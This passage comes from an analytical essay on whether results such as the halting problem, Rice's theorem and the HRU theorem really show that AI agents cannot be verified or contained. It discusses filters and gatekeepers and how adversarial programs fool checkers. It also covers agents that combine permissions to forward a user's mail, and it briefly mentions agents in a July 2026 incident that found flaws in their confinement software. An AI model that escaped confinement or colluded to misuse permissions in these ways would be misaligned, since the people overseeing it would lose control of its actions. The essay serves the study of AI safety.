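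That proof is sound, but the conclusion about access control does not follow from it. If the agent has no right to run DELETE_ROOT, the system blocks the call whether or not M halts.

Shi, Du and colleagues make a better argument with their example of an agent that has permission to read email. The agent could use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links. This is a real limit of static permissions, but it is unrelated to undecidability and would remain even if every agent stopped within a second.

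They propose to let an agent act only if trust in its information and intentions exceeds the risk of the action by some margin. Scoring trust and risk this way may be useful, but the halting problem is no reason to prefer it, because a program that computes the scores cannot predict every agent's behaviour either. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) draws a similar inference when it reports a review's argument from Rice's theorem and presents the field's shift towards dynamic risk assessment as the consequence.

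*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent only accesses approved APIs" as an example of a property that no analysis can decide for arbitrary programs. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) That claim holds for programs that can call any API, but a gateway that blocks unapproved APIs ensures that every program behind it has the property. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) also applies Rice's theorem to AI governance, but acknowledges that the question may be decidable for agents restricted to a simpler language.

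Franco and Gershenson (2026) make the broadest claim, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. In their model, an agent asks a computer to run programs, and a program is dangerous if it behaves exactly like some known dangerous one. They construct an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. No algorithm can determine for every input whether this agent will run the dangerous program.

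They also prove that no filter can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. But a filter that sometimes refuses harmless programs can block all the dangerous ones, in the extreme case by refusing everything. Their result about lists of approved tools applies only if the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program the agent gives it as data. Nora's mail assistant has no such tool. Coding agents usually do, and for them limiting what the interpreter can reach makes more sense than classifying every program it might run.

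Franco and Gershenson then consider agents with limits on memory, the size of values and running time. They find that safety is decidable for these agents if an algorithm can recognise dangerous programs, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete. Harrison and colleagues had reached the same result for access matrices without creation. The abstract's conclusion that filters and certificates can in general give only imperfect safety is much better supported than the title.

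Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, takes more care over what follows. His gatekeeper reads a program and decides whether it may run. As with leaks, a machine can eventually confirm every violation of a ban, but not every case of compliance. He gives three questions to ask before applying this to a real system:

- Does the agent submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time?
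- Is the rule about what the program visibly does, and not about its text?
- Must evidence that a machine can check support every decision?

If any answer is no, his main theorems do not apply directly. Even if all three are yes, the gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Let O be the programs it must admit and P the programs that obey the rule. It needs only a set A that a machine can check, with

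O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

For Nora's assistant, A might contain only programs that search her mail and show her the result. Pérez-Acle notes that a widely used checker for operating-system kernel extensions works this way. It admits only extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

He also tested how often the problem arises, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when he generated programs to defeat a checker, they fooled every checker that did not simulate them for the full time allowed. Random programs are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker would write.

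No filter can exactly enforce an undecidable policy on what a language model may output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) therefore recommends that such a policy specify which errors it tolerates, how often and against which adversary, and who reviews the cases the filter gets wrong.

### The halting problem and superintelligence

People made similar arguments about superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than any human, before tool-using agents became common. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that strict containment is infeasible. They reasoned that a superintelligence could include every program that a universal Turing machine can run, with input that could be as complex as the state of the world, and that containing it would require simulating such a program. A journal version followed in 2021. According to Pérez-Acle,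 who uses the same construction, the core of their proof is a program that runs a computation and does harm if the computation ever finishes.

The proof shows that no algorithm can predict harm for every program. To conclude that containment is impossible, one must also assume that it depends on such predictions. A machine that can only print "yes" or "no" on a screen cannot send an email, whatever it computes. There is good reason to doubt that such a barrier would be enough, because a misleading "yes" could do great harm, and the agents in the July 2026 incident found flaws in software that was supposed to confine them. But these reasons concern people and software, and would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

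In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; journal version 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some standard for every input. They add that a program can list infinitely many provably aligned models by building them from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's design instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model.

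This approach depends on the parts staying safe when combined. Suppose one agent can read Nora's mail and write to a shared notebook, and another can read the notebook and send messages to anyone. Neither agent can forward her mail on its own, but together they can. Franco and Gershenson report that agents proved safe individually can be unsafe as a group.

Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that the AI always stops. Anyone could then run the system on a given input and see what it does, but the guarantee does not settle what it does on *every* input. Consider a program that takes an even number above 2, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and does harm if it is not. The program always stops, but it is harmless on all inputs if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

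As Pérez-Acle notes, Melo and colleagues also study systems whose inputs have a fixed length, for which an exact check is possible. But there can still be too many inputs to check one by one. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible inputs of 100 characters. An exact check of a large model would therefore need a proof that covers many inputs at once.

### Choosing the right citation

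The HRU theorem is the right citation for claims about how access rights spread under a general rule language. The halting problem or Rice's theorem is the better source for claims about what arbitrary programs will do. None of these results is needed for claims about prompt injection. Claims in the table that have no named source are hypothetical.

| Claim | Verdict | Sentence that could replace it |
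|---|---|---|
| Whether a protection system can leak a right is undecidable in general (*When Answering Is Administering*). | correct | No algorithm can determine, for every protection system, starting configuration and right, whether the right can leak. |
| If agents cannot change the authorisation rules, the HRU safety question becomes decidable (*Subjects, Not Authors*). | correct | If agents cannot change who has which rights, they cannot gain new ones, though they may still influence the people who can change them. |
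| HRU shows that no vendor can check every policy its customers write. | too strong | If a policy language can express all HRU commands, no checker can give the right answer about the spread of rights for every policy. |
| HRU shows that nobody can prove what an agent's sub-agents will be able to do. | too strong | No method works for every set of delegation rules, but under many particular rules a short induction limits the rights of all sub-agents. |
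| Static access control is structurally incapable of governing AI agents (Shi, Du and colleagues, from Rice's theorem). | too strong | Access control can block a forbidden action without predicting it, but cannot tell whether an agent is using a permitted action for a harmful purpose. |
| Agent safety cannot be verified (Franco and Gershenson, in their title). | too strong | No algorithm can verify the safety of every agent that can run arbitrary programs, but people can prove particular properties of particular agents. |
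| HRU shows that prompt injection is unavoidable. | irrelevant | Prompt injection can misuse rights that an agent already holds, so a proof that rights cannot spread does not rule it out. |
| HRU shows that a superintelligence cannot be contained. | irrelevant | By the halting problem, no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will do harm, but containment need not depend on such predictions. |
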